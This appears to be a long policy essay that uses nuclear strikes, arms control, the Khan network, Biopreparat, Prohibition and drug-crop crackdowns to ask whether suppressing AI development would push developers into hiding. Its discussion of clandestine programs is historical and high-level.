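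Syria's reactor was also secret. Syria had not declared it to the IAEA, and North Korea was helping to build it. Destroying it removed the core of the effort, and without foreign help Syria had no obvious alternative. The lack of a known successor is weaker evidence than it seems that the program ended, because outsiders had little access to the country for most of the following years and Syria had cleared the site to stop inspectors from learning more. Reiter's account of Iraq gives reason not to treat a lack of visible activity as proof that a program has ended. Nine years after the Osirak raid, many people wrongly believed that it had ended Iraq's program.

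### Iran

Unlike all of these programs, Iran's was large, partly open to inspectors and spread over several sites before anyone bombed it. Fuhrmann had predicted for those reasons that a strike on it would be less likely to succeed.

The attacks on Iran's nuclear program began with sabotage. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached the control systems of the enrichment plant at Natanz around 2009 and changed the speed of the centrifuges until some of them broke. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that tracks nuclear programs, estimated that the worm ruined about 1,000 of the nearly 9,000 centrifuges installed there. Iran replaced them within about a year, and its stock of low-enriched uranium grew throughout. Analysts could measure the damage only because IAEA inspectors were still visiting Natanz and counting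 centrifuges.

Later sabotage provoked stronger reactions. After an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz in July 2020, Iran announced that it would build a replacement inside the nearby mountains. After an attack on the plant's power supply in April 2021, it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, closer to weapons grade than ever before. Iran had other grievances, above all the American withdrawal in 2018 from a 2015 agreement that had limited its program, so the sabotage was not the only cause.

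Over twelve days in June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran. They destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, two at Natanz and one at Fordow, a once-secret site under a mountain. The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent when the bombing began. By the agency's standard, that is enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further. The agency had found no credible sign of a coordinated weapons program.

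The strikes did delay Iran's nuclear program. In November 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called them devastating and thought they had "considerably" set back Iran's ability to get a bomb, as CNA reported in *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. He added that a country with enough knowledge and technology can rebuild. In October 2026, sixteen months after the first strikes, not even Israel alleged that Iran was enriching uranium, according to *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (The Korea Times, 2026).

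The attacks on Iran delayed its nuclear program but also made it harder to monitor. Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost daily. On 12 June, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors see it. Israel attacked the next day, and the agency cancelled the visit. A year later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was and so could not check its status, according to its report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

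Inspectors' access then shrank in two steps. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025, signed an agreement on new inspection procedures in September, and cancelled it in November, on the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution on Iran. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records that by late February 2026 inspectors had still been back to 12 of the 13 declared facilities that the bombing had left intact. The thirteenth was a building site without nuclear material. They had seen none of the bombed facilities. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again and started a longer war, which paused and then resumed in July. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported in November that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter.

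Nobody outside Iran can now account for the uranium. Grossi estimated in March 2026 that slightly more than 200 kilograms of the 60 percent material, roughly half of it, was in the tunnels at Isfahan, and that some remained at Natanz. Satellite images showed regular traffic near the tunnel entrances. By mid-November, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the IAEA could not establish the location of any of the highly enriched uranium, or of about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched material. The agency lost track of Iran's centrifuge stocks years before the strikes, and has had no access to the workshops that make the machines since February 2021. The US State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

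The two sides disagree about who caused this. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling and point out that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. The day before Israel attacked, the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations over undeclared material and sites, so Iran was hiding things before the attack. Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* reports that Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, blamed the attacks for the loss of knowledge and refused to give detailed information about sites to an agency whose members bomb them. Iran has an incentive to withhold accurate information about where the uranium is, because it would also help anyone planning another attack.

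A fall in visibility weakens later strikes. In the invented field of four programs, a second strike at unchanged visibility lowered the leader's expected capability from 64 to 50. If every survivor halves its visibility after the first strike, the second lowers it only to 57, so hiding removes about half of the extra delay. The leader's expected caution also falls less, to 0.33 instead of 0.27, because the careful programs hide too in this calculation.

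### New sites under mountains

Iran has also been digging at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex it began in 2020 about two kilometers from the Natanz plant. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction there in 2026 than in any earlier year. He and his colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, combined radar and optical images from six years. According to OKDIARIO's *Ni las bombas ni el acuerdo con EEUU lo han frenado* (2026), which describes their work, the initial excavation lasted until April 2024, a quieter period followed, and heavy use of all the site's roads began in January 2026. Crews reinforced the tunnel entrances and cleared away heaps of excavated rock, which suggests they had moved from digging to building inside.

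The images cannot show what is in the tunnels. Israel believes Iran has stored advanced centrifuges and part of its uranium there (Yeung 2026, *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility*). When a reporter asked President Trump about the centrifuges in July, he said Iran may have moved them, but "we don't have it on record" (Sutherland and Cleary 2026, *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*). Iran denies doing nuclear work at the site. By the start of November, the United States had not struck it, but Trump was still threatening to (NDTV Profit, *'Can Do That In 10 Mins'*).

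A second, newer site, Behjatabad, lies between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. The Institute for Science and International Security first spotted work at the site in December 2025, six months after the first strikes. By June 2026 two tunnel areas were under construction, at a pace the institute called unusual. Hindustan Times' *Construction of new underground facility underway near Iran's Isfahan, satellite images show* quotes the institute's estimate that the security perimeter will enclose about 5,000 hectares. In The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026), Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says his country builds underground because of the threat of American and Israeli attack.

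This is good evidence of hardening, but it does not establish that Iran has a covert program. Analysts can see both mountains from space and have in effect published their coordinates, and Pickaxe Mountain was under construction five years before the June 2025 strikes. Iran has hidden the contents: the uranium, the centrifuges and whatever its engineers are doing with them. If a secret enrichment plant is running, it will probably come to light as Iraq's did, through a defector, a war or a later inspection. The lack of proof after eighteen months is only weak evidence that no such plant exists, since nobody outside Iraq had understood the scale of its program after nine years.

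### When a hidden program follows

Iraq's responses to the 1981 raid and the 1991 war are unusually easy to compare, because Saddam was in power both times and had many of the same scientists. He built a large secret program after the raid but not after the war. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it. The 1991 bombing was far heavier, but it missed important sites, so the bombing alone can't explain the difference. After the war, Iraq also faced severe sanctions and inspectors who had the right to search anywhere. In 1981, Israel destroyed one building and left, while the IAEA went on inspecting the ruins.

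A strike can push a program into hiding only if some of it was in the open, as at Osirak and Natanz. Germany and Syria were already working in secret, and an attack on a secret program that depends on one plant leaves less of it to hide. Today's leading AI developers are publicly known, as Osirak was, and depend on chips from a few suppliers, as Iraq depended on French fuel.

A covert successor program also needs something to build on. Iraq had its scientists, oil money and nearly ten years without serious interference, and it could switch to a method that did not need the reactor. Iran still has its engineers and probably a few hundred kilograms of uranium enriched most of the way to weapons grade. Like a copy of model weights, that stock is small and easy to move, and most of the work has already gone into it. Weights are harder to eliminate by theft or bombing, though, because a developer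 can make many copies.

A government must also still have a motive to rebuild. Saddam wanted a bomb more after the 1981 raid than before it, and the raid did not threaten his rule. A government that falls, or that trades its program for something it values more, has no reason to rebuild. By the end of 2026 Iran had the skilled staff, the material and a stronger motive than before, and nobody was inspecting the sites that mattered. Its position was closer to Iraq's in 1981 than after 1991, except that foreign intelligence services were now watching it very closely.

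## How arms control produced hidden weapons programs

Governments have bombed only a few weapons programs, and have much more often used treaties, inspections, export controls and sanctions. These measures can also suppress weapons development only partly, because they stop some programs and miss others. A government that still wants the weapon may hide its work instead of ending it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Four years later, India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on which nuclear goods to sell and on what terms. The United States also passed laws that cut off aid to countries trading in equipment for making bomb material.

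### Why some governments hide

At least 29 countries have made some effort toward nuclear weapons, 19 have tried to build them and 10 have succeeded, according to MIT News' *How countries go nuclear and why some do not*. Most scholars before Vipin Narang studied why countries pursue these weapons. In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), Narang, a political scientist at MIT, studies how they do it and sorts their methods into four strategies.

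| Strategy | What the government does | Who used it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Acquires skills and facilities for a bomb but puts off the decision to build one | Japan, West Germany, Sweden, Brazil and others | No bomb unless the government changes strategy |
| Sprinting | Builds a bomb as fast as it can, with little effort to hide its aim | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India | All six succeeded |
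| Sheltered pursuit | Builds a bomb while a major power tolerates the work and protects it from others | Israel, Pakistan from 1980, North Korea | All three succeeded |
| Hiding | Puts secrecy ahead of speed and tries to finish before anyone finds out | Ten countries, including Iraq, Libya, Syria and South Africa | Only South Africa succeeded |

Narang thinks a government's circumstances largely determine its choice. Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of the book, lays out the conditions in order:

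1. A government that faces no acute threat develops nuclear technology and keeps its options open.
2. A government that faces a threat but has a firm guarantee from a powerful ally also hedges, in case the ally lets it down.
3. A government with a threat and no guarantee still hedges if its leaders can't agree to build a bomb.
4. If they do agree, and the country is too strong for outsiders to stop, it sprints.
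5. If outsiders could stop it but a major power will protect it, it builds under that protection.
6. If outsiders could stop it and nobody will protect it, it hides.

These conditions match 40 of the 46 strategies that Narang identified, counting each strategy separately when a country switched. He knew the cases when he devised the conditions, so this good fit is weaker evidence of how well they would predict new cases.

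Sanctions and export controls change the outcome of the last three conditions by making more countries vulnerable to outside pressure. A country that might once have sprinted then has to find a protector, hide or give up. By Narang's approximate dates, all ten attempts at hiding began in 1970 or later. The displacement claim would predict this, but Narang notes that sprinting also declined because most countries strong enough to sprint already had the bomb.

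Secrecy also appears to slow programs down. Narang's six sprints averaged about six years, although France, China and India had done years of work before sprinting. The nine unsuccessful attempts at hiding averaged eleven years. Every country in his data that tried to build a bomb and failed had tried in secret.

Many scholars think hiders fail because they lack skilled scientists and good management, while Narang thinks secrecy forces them into slow and inefficient methods, which also give spies more time to find them. Both explanations probably apply to Iraq. The difference matters for AI because a major power or a leading AI company that went into hiding would have plenty of skill. If incompetence explains most of the failures, the nuclear record gives little reason to expect such a program to be slow.

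South Africa built its nuclear bombs in the 1980s and dismantled them before the world learned of them in 1993. The United States had suspected a program but knew little about it. Narang thinks this was partly because American intelligence covered the Southern Hemisphere poorly, and partly because South Africa was good at disguising what its enrichment plant could do.

Pakistan also succeeded, but only partly by hiding. It worked in secret from 1972, and outsiders had discovered its enrichment program by 1979. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help too much to keep pressing it. Pakistan finished its bomb under American protection, using the enrichment program it had begun in secret. Counting Pakistan as a successful hider doubles the success rate to two in ten.

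### The small centrifuge plant

A government can hide a bomb program more easily if it uses uranium centrifuges instead of plutonium. A plutonium program needs a reactor, whose heat satellites can detect, and a chemical plant that releases radioactive gases when it treats the used fuel. A centrifuge plant needs neither, uses little electricity, and can occupy an ordinary-looking building. It also leaks very little because the uranium gas inside the machines is below atmospheric pressure, so a small hole lets air in instead of letting gas out.

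Uranium enrichment became easier to hide as it came to need less power and space. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes an account of this change by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT. American enrichment in the 1940s used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could have built a centrifuge plant that made enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would have fitted in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014 Kemp estimated that such a plant could cost as little as $20 million.

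Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Starting from natural uranium, one bomb's worth takes about 5,000 units. Iran's first centrifuge model produces a little less than one unit a year, so a plant making one bomb's worth a year would need more than 5,000 of them, or perhaps 1,000 of Iran's newer ones. Fueling a large power reactor takes about 100,000 units a year. A hidden plant making one bomb's worth a year can therefore be about a twentieth the size of a plant that fuels one reactor.

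Governments recognized the problem early. In 1954, Brazil secretly sent chemists to occupied West Germany and tried to buy centrifuges, but the American occupation authorities refused, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Those machines would have taken many years to make enough uranium for a bomb. But an early study by Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant for a few weapons. The Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* notes that this would still require solving complex technical problems.

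Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with formerly secret American and British studies. He concluded that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials, and that a secret plant is very hard to detect. If so, supply controls can't stop a determined government, and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons depends on changing what governments want.

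Kemp's evidence is about whether controls can stop centrifuges, and it doesn't show that controls pushed countries toward them. Narang provides some support for that claim. He argues that governments first decide to hide a program and then look for technology that is easy to hide. Taiwan and Syria tried to hide plutonium programs, and he thinks the choice of plutonium may have made them easier to discover. Iraq switched from a reactor to enrichment after Israel bombed Osirak.

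North Korea is a clearer example of a restriction shifting weapons work to another method. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and new power reactors. While the agreement was in force, North Korea pursued uranium enrichment instead. The United States was late in meeting its commitments, so the freeze may not have been North Korea's only reason for doing so. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a new hall at Yongbyon that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. Satellites had photographed the complex for decades, but outsiders had not publicly identified the hall as an enrichment plant.

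Kemp probably makes building centrifuges sound easier than it was for most states that tried it in secret. Iraq had money and staff, but only one working centrifuge by August 1990. Iran, Libya and North Korea all bought centrifuge technology from abroad. They may have done so only because buying was quicker, but it is odd that so many relied on the same supplier if nearly any country could have built its own machines. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins takes Kemp's argument seriously but points out that Americans have disagreed since 1945 about whether to restrict supply or reduce demand, and he doubts that one article will settle the question.

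### The Khan network

That supplier was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and information about Urenco's suppliers home to Pakistan. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, trace the spread of the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

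Before 1974, countries that wanted the bomb usually got what they needed from friendly governments, spying or civil nuclear projects. Black markets became more important when suppliers tightened their rules after India's nuclear test that year, according to *Nuclear black markets other countries* (2009). Pakistan bought through a network of embassies, front companies, false customers and Pakistanis living abroad. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman and one of A. Q. Khan's main suppliers, claimed to have worked with "maybe even 1,000" European companies, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported.

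Fitzpatrick, who edited a 2007 study of Khan's network for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, writes in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* that much of the clandestine nuclear trade was not explicitly illegal because it used loopholes in national export laws. In his account, black-market sellers had generally been private merchants and the buyers had been governments. Khan first bought for Pakistan and then for his own purposes, and the operation became a largely private criminal business involving at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen. Its members were loosely connected across several countries, with no strict hierarchy, so stopping one did not necessarily stop the others.

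It is less clear whether the controls created this market or merely failed to stop it. Albright and Hinderstein, who studied the network at the Institute for Science and International Security, wrote that it adapted to and benefited from voluntary controls that applied to only some countries. It recruited suppliers even in countries that belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Fitzpatrick blamed weak controls and the fatalism of Western suppliers, many of whom reasoned that if they did not sell, somebody else would. Both explanations can be true, because controls gave a middleman something valuable to sell and gaps in them let him obtain it. Tighter controls would have let him charge more but left him with fewer suppliers.

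Using a shared supplier also made the customers easier to find. American and British intelligence penetrated the network, and in October 2003 officials seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. That December, Libya gave up its program, which by Narang's dating had lasted more than twenty years without producing a bomb. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. The trade continued after this exposure. According to Time's *A New Nuke Black Market for Iran?*, Fitzpatrick said in 2007 that Iran was still trying to buy from some of the same people and firms and kept changing the countries it bought through.

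### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. The United States had announced in 1969 that it was ending its own offensive program. The Soviet Union signed the treaty while beginning a massive expansion of a program that dated from the 1920s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

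In 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organization that appeared to do civilian medical and agricultural research. According to The Guardian's (2001) obituary of Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist there, the defense ministry offered him a laboratory in 1974 with an unlimited budget and 400 of the best scientists, supposedly to help Soviet microbiology compete with the West. The laboratory's official work was on vaccines and crop protection. Pasechnik realized that he had joined a weapons program only after the laboratory was running.

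In one set of estimates, the Federation of American Scientists found that the Soviet biological weapons program had at least 47 laboratories and test sites and more than 40,000 workers. These included 9,000 scientists, of whom 1,000 to 2,000 were experts on deadly pathogens. Alibek, a former senior manager at Biopreparat, describes in his memoir *Biohazard* more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan and the involvement of the ministries of defense, agriculture and health, the Academy of Sciences and the KGB. The memoir is one man's account, but Pasechnik had independently described a vast program before him.

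Western governments suspected that the program existed, especially after an anthrax leak in 1979, but they did not know its size until Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989. He reported that it was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Alibek defected in 1992, and that year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the program had continued after the convention and ordered its end.

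The Soviet biological weapons program was already old and secret when the Biological Weapons Convention banned such weapons, though Biopreparat is often the first example people give of a ban driving work underground. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to expand the program, because advances in genetics made new weapons seem possible and many officials did not believe that the United States had really stopped its own work. The ban did change how the Soviet Union hid the program, since a country that had promised to have no such weapons needed a civilian explanation for its laboratories.

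The case is stronger evidence of a selection effect, because the United States gave up its program, which was easier to learn about, while the Soviet Union enlarged one that outsiders could hardly see. The Soviet Union could disguise its program as medical work because the same buildings, equipment and training can serve medicine or weapons. Similarly, someone looking at a data center from outside can't tell whether its chips are training a dangerous AI model or running a web service.

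### How outsiders found the secret sites

The IAEA's original inspections could not have found most hidden programs. Inspectors counted the nuclear material a country declared and checked that none was missing. *Nonproliferation, Safeguards, and Export Controls*, a set of MIT course slides, lists several routes to a bomb, including leaving the NPT and building covert plants while staying in it. Traditional inspections could detect only the diversion of material from a declared site.

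| Program or site | Exposed | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's weapons program | 1988 | A senior scientist who was a CIA informant fled to the United States |
| Biopreparat | 1989 | Pasechnik defected |
| Iraq's enrichment program | 1991 | Iraq lost a war and had to accept searches |
| Natanz, Iran | 2002 | An exiled opposition group announced it |
| Libya's centrifuge program | 2003 | Intelligence agencies penetrated the Khan network |
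| al Kibar, Syria | 2007 | Israeli intelligence obtained photographs of the reactor |
| Fordow, Iran | 2009 | Western intelligence agencies tracked its construction |
| Enrichment hall at Yongbyon, North Korea | 2010 | North Korea showed it to visitors |

Routine inspection of declared sites exposed none of these programs. Most came to light through insiders or spies, which suggests that a program's staff and suppliers can be harder to hide than its buildings. The table can't include programs that nobody has found, so it is weak evidence of how likely a hidden program is to be discovered.

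In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington and publicly revealed the site at Natanz, where Iran was building underground halls for some 50,000 centrifuges. American intelligence may already have known about it. The rules Iran then followed required it to declare a new plant only six months before bringing in nuclear material, so building Natanz without telling the IAEA did not by itself break them.

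Inspectors first visited Natanz in February 2003 and later found violations at other sites. They asked to take samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had secretly tested centrifuges. Iran delayed the sampling for months and renovated the building, but the samples still contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said it had bought contaminated second-hand parts, and the IAEA later traced much of the contamination to Pakistan. RUSI's *The nuclear black market* recounts how this investigation helped expose Khan's network.

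In 2003, Iran agreed to declare any new plant as soon as it decided to build one, but in 2007 it went back to the old rule, which required notice only six months before nuclear material entered a plant. The IAEA said Iran could not make this change on its own. On 21 September 2009, Iran told the agency that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that the plant was at Fordow, near the city of Qom, and that their intelligence agencies had been watching it for years. American officials believed Iran had written to the IAEA because it had learned that the plant was no longer secret.

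Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power reactor. Using Iran's first model, the plant could have done about 2,700 units of separative work a year, enough to make one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium every two years. Starting from uranium already enriched for reactor fuel, it could have made enough for one or two bombs a year, because most of the work would already have been done. A hidden plant is therefore much more useful to a country that also has a large open plant to supply the reactor-grade uranium.

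After its failure in Iraq, the IAEA gained stronger powers. It began swabbing surfaces for traces of nuclear material, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement. Countries that sign it must also tell inspectors about their uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many of these places with 24 hours' notice and take samples. About 140 countries now have the protocol in force. Iran followed it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, but it was free to stop and did so both times during disputes with Western governments.

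### What the controls prevented

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had 57 member states by the end of 1970 and has 191 now. Knox and Squassoni (2021) report that most observers credit the treaty with the pivotal role in halting the spread of the bomb, but also point to clandestine programs in Iraq and Iran, unreported activities in South Korea, Egypt and elsewhere, and North Korea's departure from the treaty.

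The treaty does not account for every country without a bomb, since many never wanted one and others relied on the United States to defend them. Shaw criticizes Narang for studying only countries that seriously considered nuclear weapons, which leaves unexplained why most countries never did. Narang himself suspects that the rules had their strongest effect on those other countries, by discouraging their governments from starting. If he is right, a list of hidden programs leaves out the main achievement of the controls.

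*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argues that civil nuclear power has also led to weapons less often than many people expected. A country with a civil program has the engineers and some of the equipment for a bomb, but it also has foreign suppliers who can withdraw and inspectors who regularly talk to its staff. Allowing open work under inspection may therefore have prevented more weapons than banning the technology would have.

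Narang argues that even the secrecy helped other countries, because it made weapons programs inefficient and left time to detect them. In IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017), he gives Iraq and Libya as examples, and the article adds that North Korea's secretive program succeeded. His later book attributes that success to Chinese protection. The rules did not stop North Korea, which many governments particularly wanted to stop.

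Narang also says that when a hider succeeds, the weapon ends up with "precisely the states you least want" to have it. This is close to the displacement claim, and how much it counts against the controls depends on how much worse a hider's bomb is than an ordinary one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty countries want the bomb and eighteen would get it if nobody interfered. Under strict controls, twelve give up and eight hide, and each hider has a one in ten chance of success, so an average of 0.8 countries get the bomb. The controls then reduce the total danger unless a hider's bomb is more than about 22 times as dangerous as an ordinary one.

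A ratio of 22 seems much too high for nuclear weapons. Some people in the AI debate believe that a single careless developer could kill everyone while a careful one would be nearly harmless, and for them a ratio above 22 is quite possible. Someone who thinks open developers are almost as dangerous as hidden ones would put the ratio close to one, and would favor controls even if hiders succeeded much more often than they did with nuclear weapons.

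## Who stays in a banned trade, and where it moves

Only about thirty governments have worked toward a nuclear weapon, which is too few to show what suppression usually does. Bans on alcohol, drugs and cryptocurrency mining affected many thousands of producers, and researchers can compare prices, arrests, hospital patients and computing power before and after them. These records help separate four effects a ban can have, which are changes in how much people sell and how strong the product is, where they produce it, how they produce it, and who stays in business. The displacement claim depends most on the last effect, which has the weakest evidence.

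### How much Americans drank under Prohibition

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution banned the making, transport and sale of alcoholic drinks. Nobody has a direct record of how much Americans drank in those years, because officials had measured drinking through tax receipts and bootleggers paid no tax.

In 1991 the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated alcohol consumption during Prohibition from four statistics that normally rise and fall with drinking: deaths from cirrhosis, deaths from alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness, and mental hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis. They measured how closely each one followed consumption in years with tax records, then used those relationships to fill in the missing years. By their estimate, drinking fell at first to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then climbed back to 60 or 70 percent within several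 years. It stayed near that level right after repeal and took about another decade to recover fully.

If that is right, a law that millions of people broke still cut drinking by about a third for more than ten years. But the four statistics are imperfect. Cirrhosis deaths drop soon after heavy drinkers stop and take years to rise after people start again, so they can stay low even after drinking has risen again. Drunkenness arrests depend partly on how eager the police are to make them.

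Miron later became more doubtful. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. He suggested that people may have wanted alcohol almost regardless of price, that the ban may have made it more attractive, or that bootleggers may have kept prices low by avoiding taxes and regulations. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found that state bans had a minimal effect on cirrhosis and that part of the national decline came before 1920. Federal wartime measures may have contributed to that early decline, so simply comparing the years before and after 1920 overstates Prohibition's effect.

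### Whether bans favor stronger products

In 1986 Richard Cowan, an American campaigner for legal cannabis, named the "iron law of prohibition", which holds that harder enforcement makes drugs stronger, because a stronger drug takes up less space for the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bribes and the risk of arrest cost a smuggler $1,000 for each truckload of 1,000 liters. A truckload of beer with 4 percent alcohol carries 40 liters of pure alcohol, so these costs come to $25 per liter of alcohol. A truckload of whiskey with 40 percent carries 400 liters, so they come to $2.50.

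Mark Thornton applied the idea to Prohibition in a 1991 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes drug bans. He reported that beer prices rose by more than 700 percent and spirits prices by 270 percent, so beer became more than twice as expensive relative to spirits as before. He concluded that Americans drank more spirits in total than they had before the ban. His prices came from Irving Fisher, an economist who campaigned for Prohibition and had cited them as proof that it was working. Neither man was neutral, and black-market prices from the 1920s are patchy. Fisher's figures also fit badly with Miron's suggestion that prices hardly rose.

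*What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* points out that the alcohol industry routinely uses this account of Prohibition to resist higher prices and limits on advertising. That helps explain why people repeat the account so often, though it doesn't make it false.

Fentanyl is the strongest modern example of how smuggling favors compact drugs. According to *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic*, this synthetic opioid entered heroin supplies around 2012 or 2013, and it and its chemical relatives can be 30 to 10,000 times as potent as heroin. Caulkins (2025), in *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission Public Hearing on Methamphetamine*, describes dealers who once ordered nearly pure fentanyl powder directly from China. They could dilute one ounce into more than 14,000 counterfeit pills, which weighed 1.7 kilograms in total and were less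 than 2 percent fentanyl. The drug therefore traveled at about one-sixtieth of its final weight.

Methamphetamine fits the iron law less well. US sentencing rules treat one gram of the pure drug like ten grams of a mixture, which should encourage dealers to dilute it. But Caulkins found that they barely dilute it, with street dealers' methamphetamine averaging 91.3 percent pure, against 95.2 percent for high-level suppliers. When the US government restricted the chemicals that producers need, the purity of heroin and methamphetamine fell. Potency also rises without police pressure, as in legal US cannabis shops, which sell extracts several times as strong as the plant. The iron law explains fairly well what people choose to smuggle over long distances, but it does not predict potency in general.

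The closest thing to whiskey in AI is finished model weights, which fit on a few storage drives. Searching for large data centers would also give the remaining developers more reason to look for methods that need fewer chips.

### Coca fields and trafficking routes

Coca, the plant used to make cocaine, grows mainly in Peru, Bolivia and Colombia. During the 1990s, governments attacked the crop in Peru and Bolivia. United Nations estimates show that between 1995 and 2000 the area under coca fell from about 115,000 to 43,000 hectares in Peru and from 49,000 to 15,000 in Bolivia, but rose from 51,000 to 163,000 in Colombia. The total barely changed, from 215,000 to 221,000.

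Few Peruvian farmers moved to Colombia. Buyers there still wanted coca, and other farmers planted it. Eradication was only one cause of the shift. Peru's air force, with American help, had also begun shooting down planes that carried half-processed coca to Colombia, and the price of Peruvian leaf collapsed.

When Colombia sprayed and uprooted its own coca in the 2000s, planting grew again in Peru and Bolivia. Sources disagree on how much of the loss this replaced. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell 2015) cites evidence that the total area under coca stayed the same. UN figures show it fell by about 30 percent between 2000 and 2010, although farmers were getting more cocaine from each hectare by then.

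Police do not choose targets at random, which makes it hard to compare places with and without crackdowns. Dell, an economist, got around this by comparing Mexican towns where a mayoral candidate from the National Action Party (PAN) had barely won with towns where one had barely lost. President Felipe Calderón, also of the PAN, began a campaign against drug traffickers in December 2006, and PAN mayors were more likely to ask for federal help. Dell's main sample had 152 towns where the margin was five percentage points or less. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of 25 characteristics, such as income, population and distance from the United States, so it was close to chance which towns got the crackdown.

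Dell then built a model of Mexico's road network, in which traffickers take the cheapest route from the places that grow or make drugs to the US border and avoid towns with a newly elected PAN mayor. Each narrow victory changed the predicted routes elsewhere in the country. When a new predicted route ran through a town, the value of the drugs seized there rose by 18 percent. Dell had not used the seizures to predict the routes, so they are a fair test of the model. The monthly chance of a drug-related killing in such a town also rose, from 4.8 to 6.2 percent.

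Seizures show that some traffic moved to new routes, but Dell could not estimate how much moved and how much was abandoned, because nobody knows what share of all drugs the police catch. She thought a large, lasting fall in drug use was unlikely, partly because Mexican heroin's share of the US market had grown during the campaign. She also noted that displacement should be weaker for crimes that depend on a particular place. AI chips can travel like other freight, but a large training run also needs a site with a very large power supply.

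### Methamphetamine and recovery time

In the mid-1990s, American methamphetamine makers relied on ephedrine, an ingredient in cold medicines that legal wholesalers sold in bulk. In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that appear to have supplied more than half of the ingredients used to make methamphetamine nationwide. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 percent, treatment admissions by 35 percent, and the share of arrestees who tested positive for methamphetamine by 55 percent.

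The effect was large but short-lived. The price returned to normal within four months. Purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests were near their old levels within 18 months.

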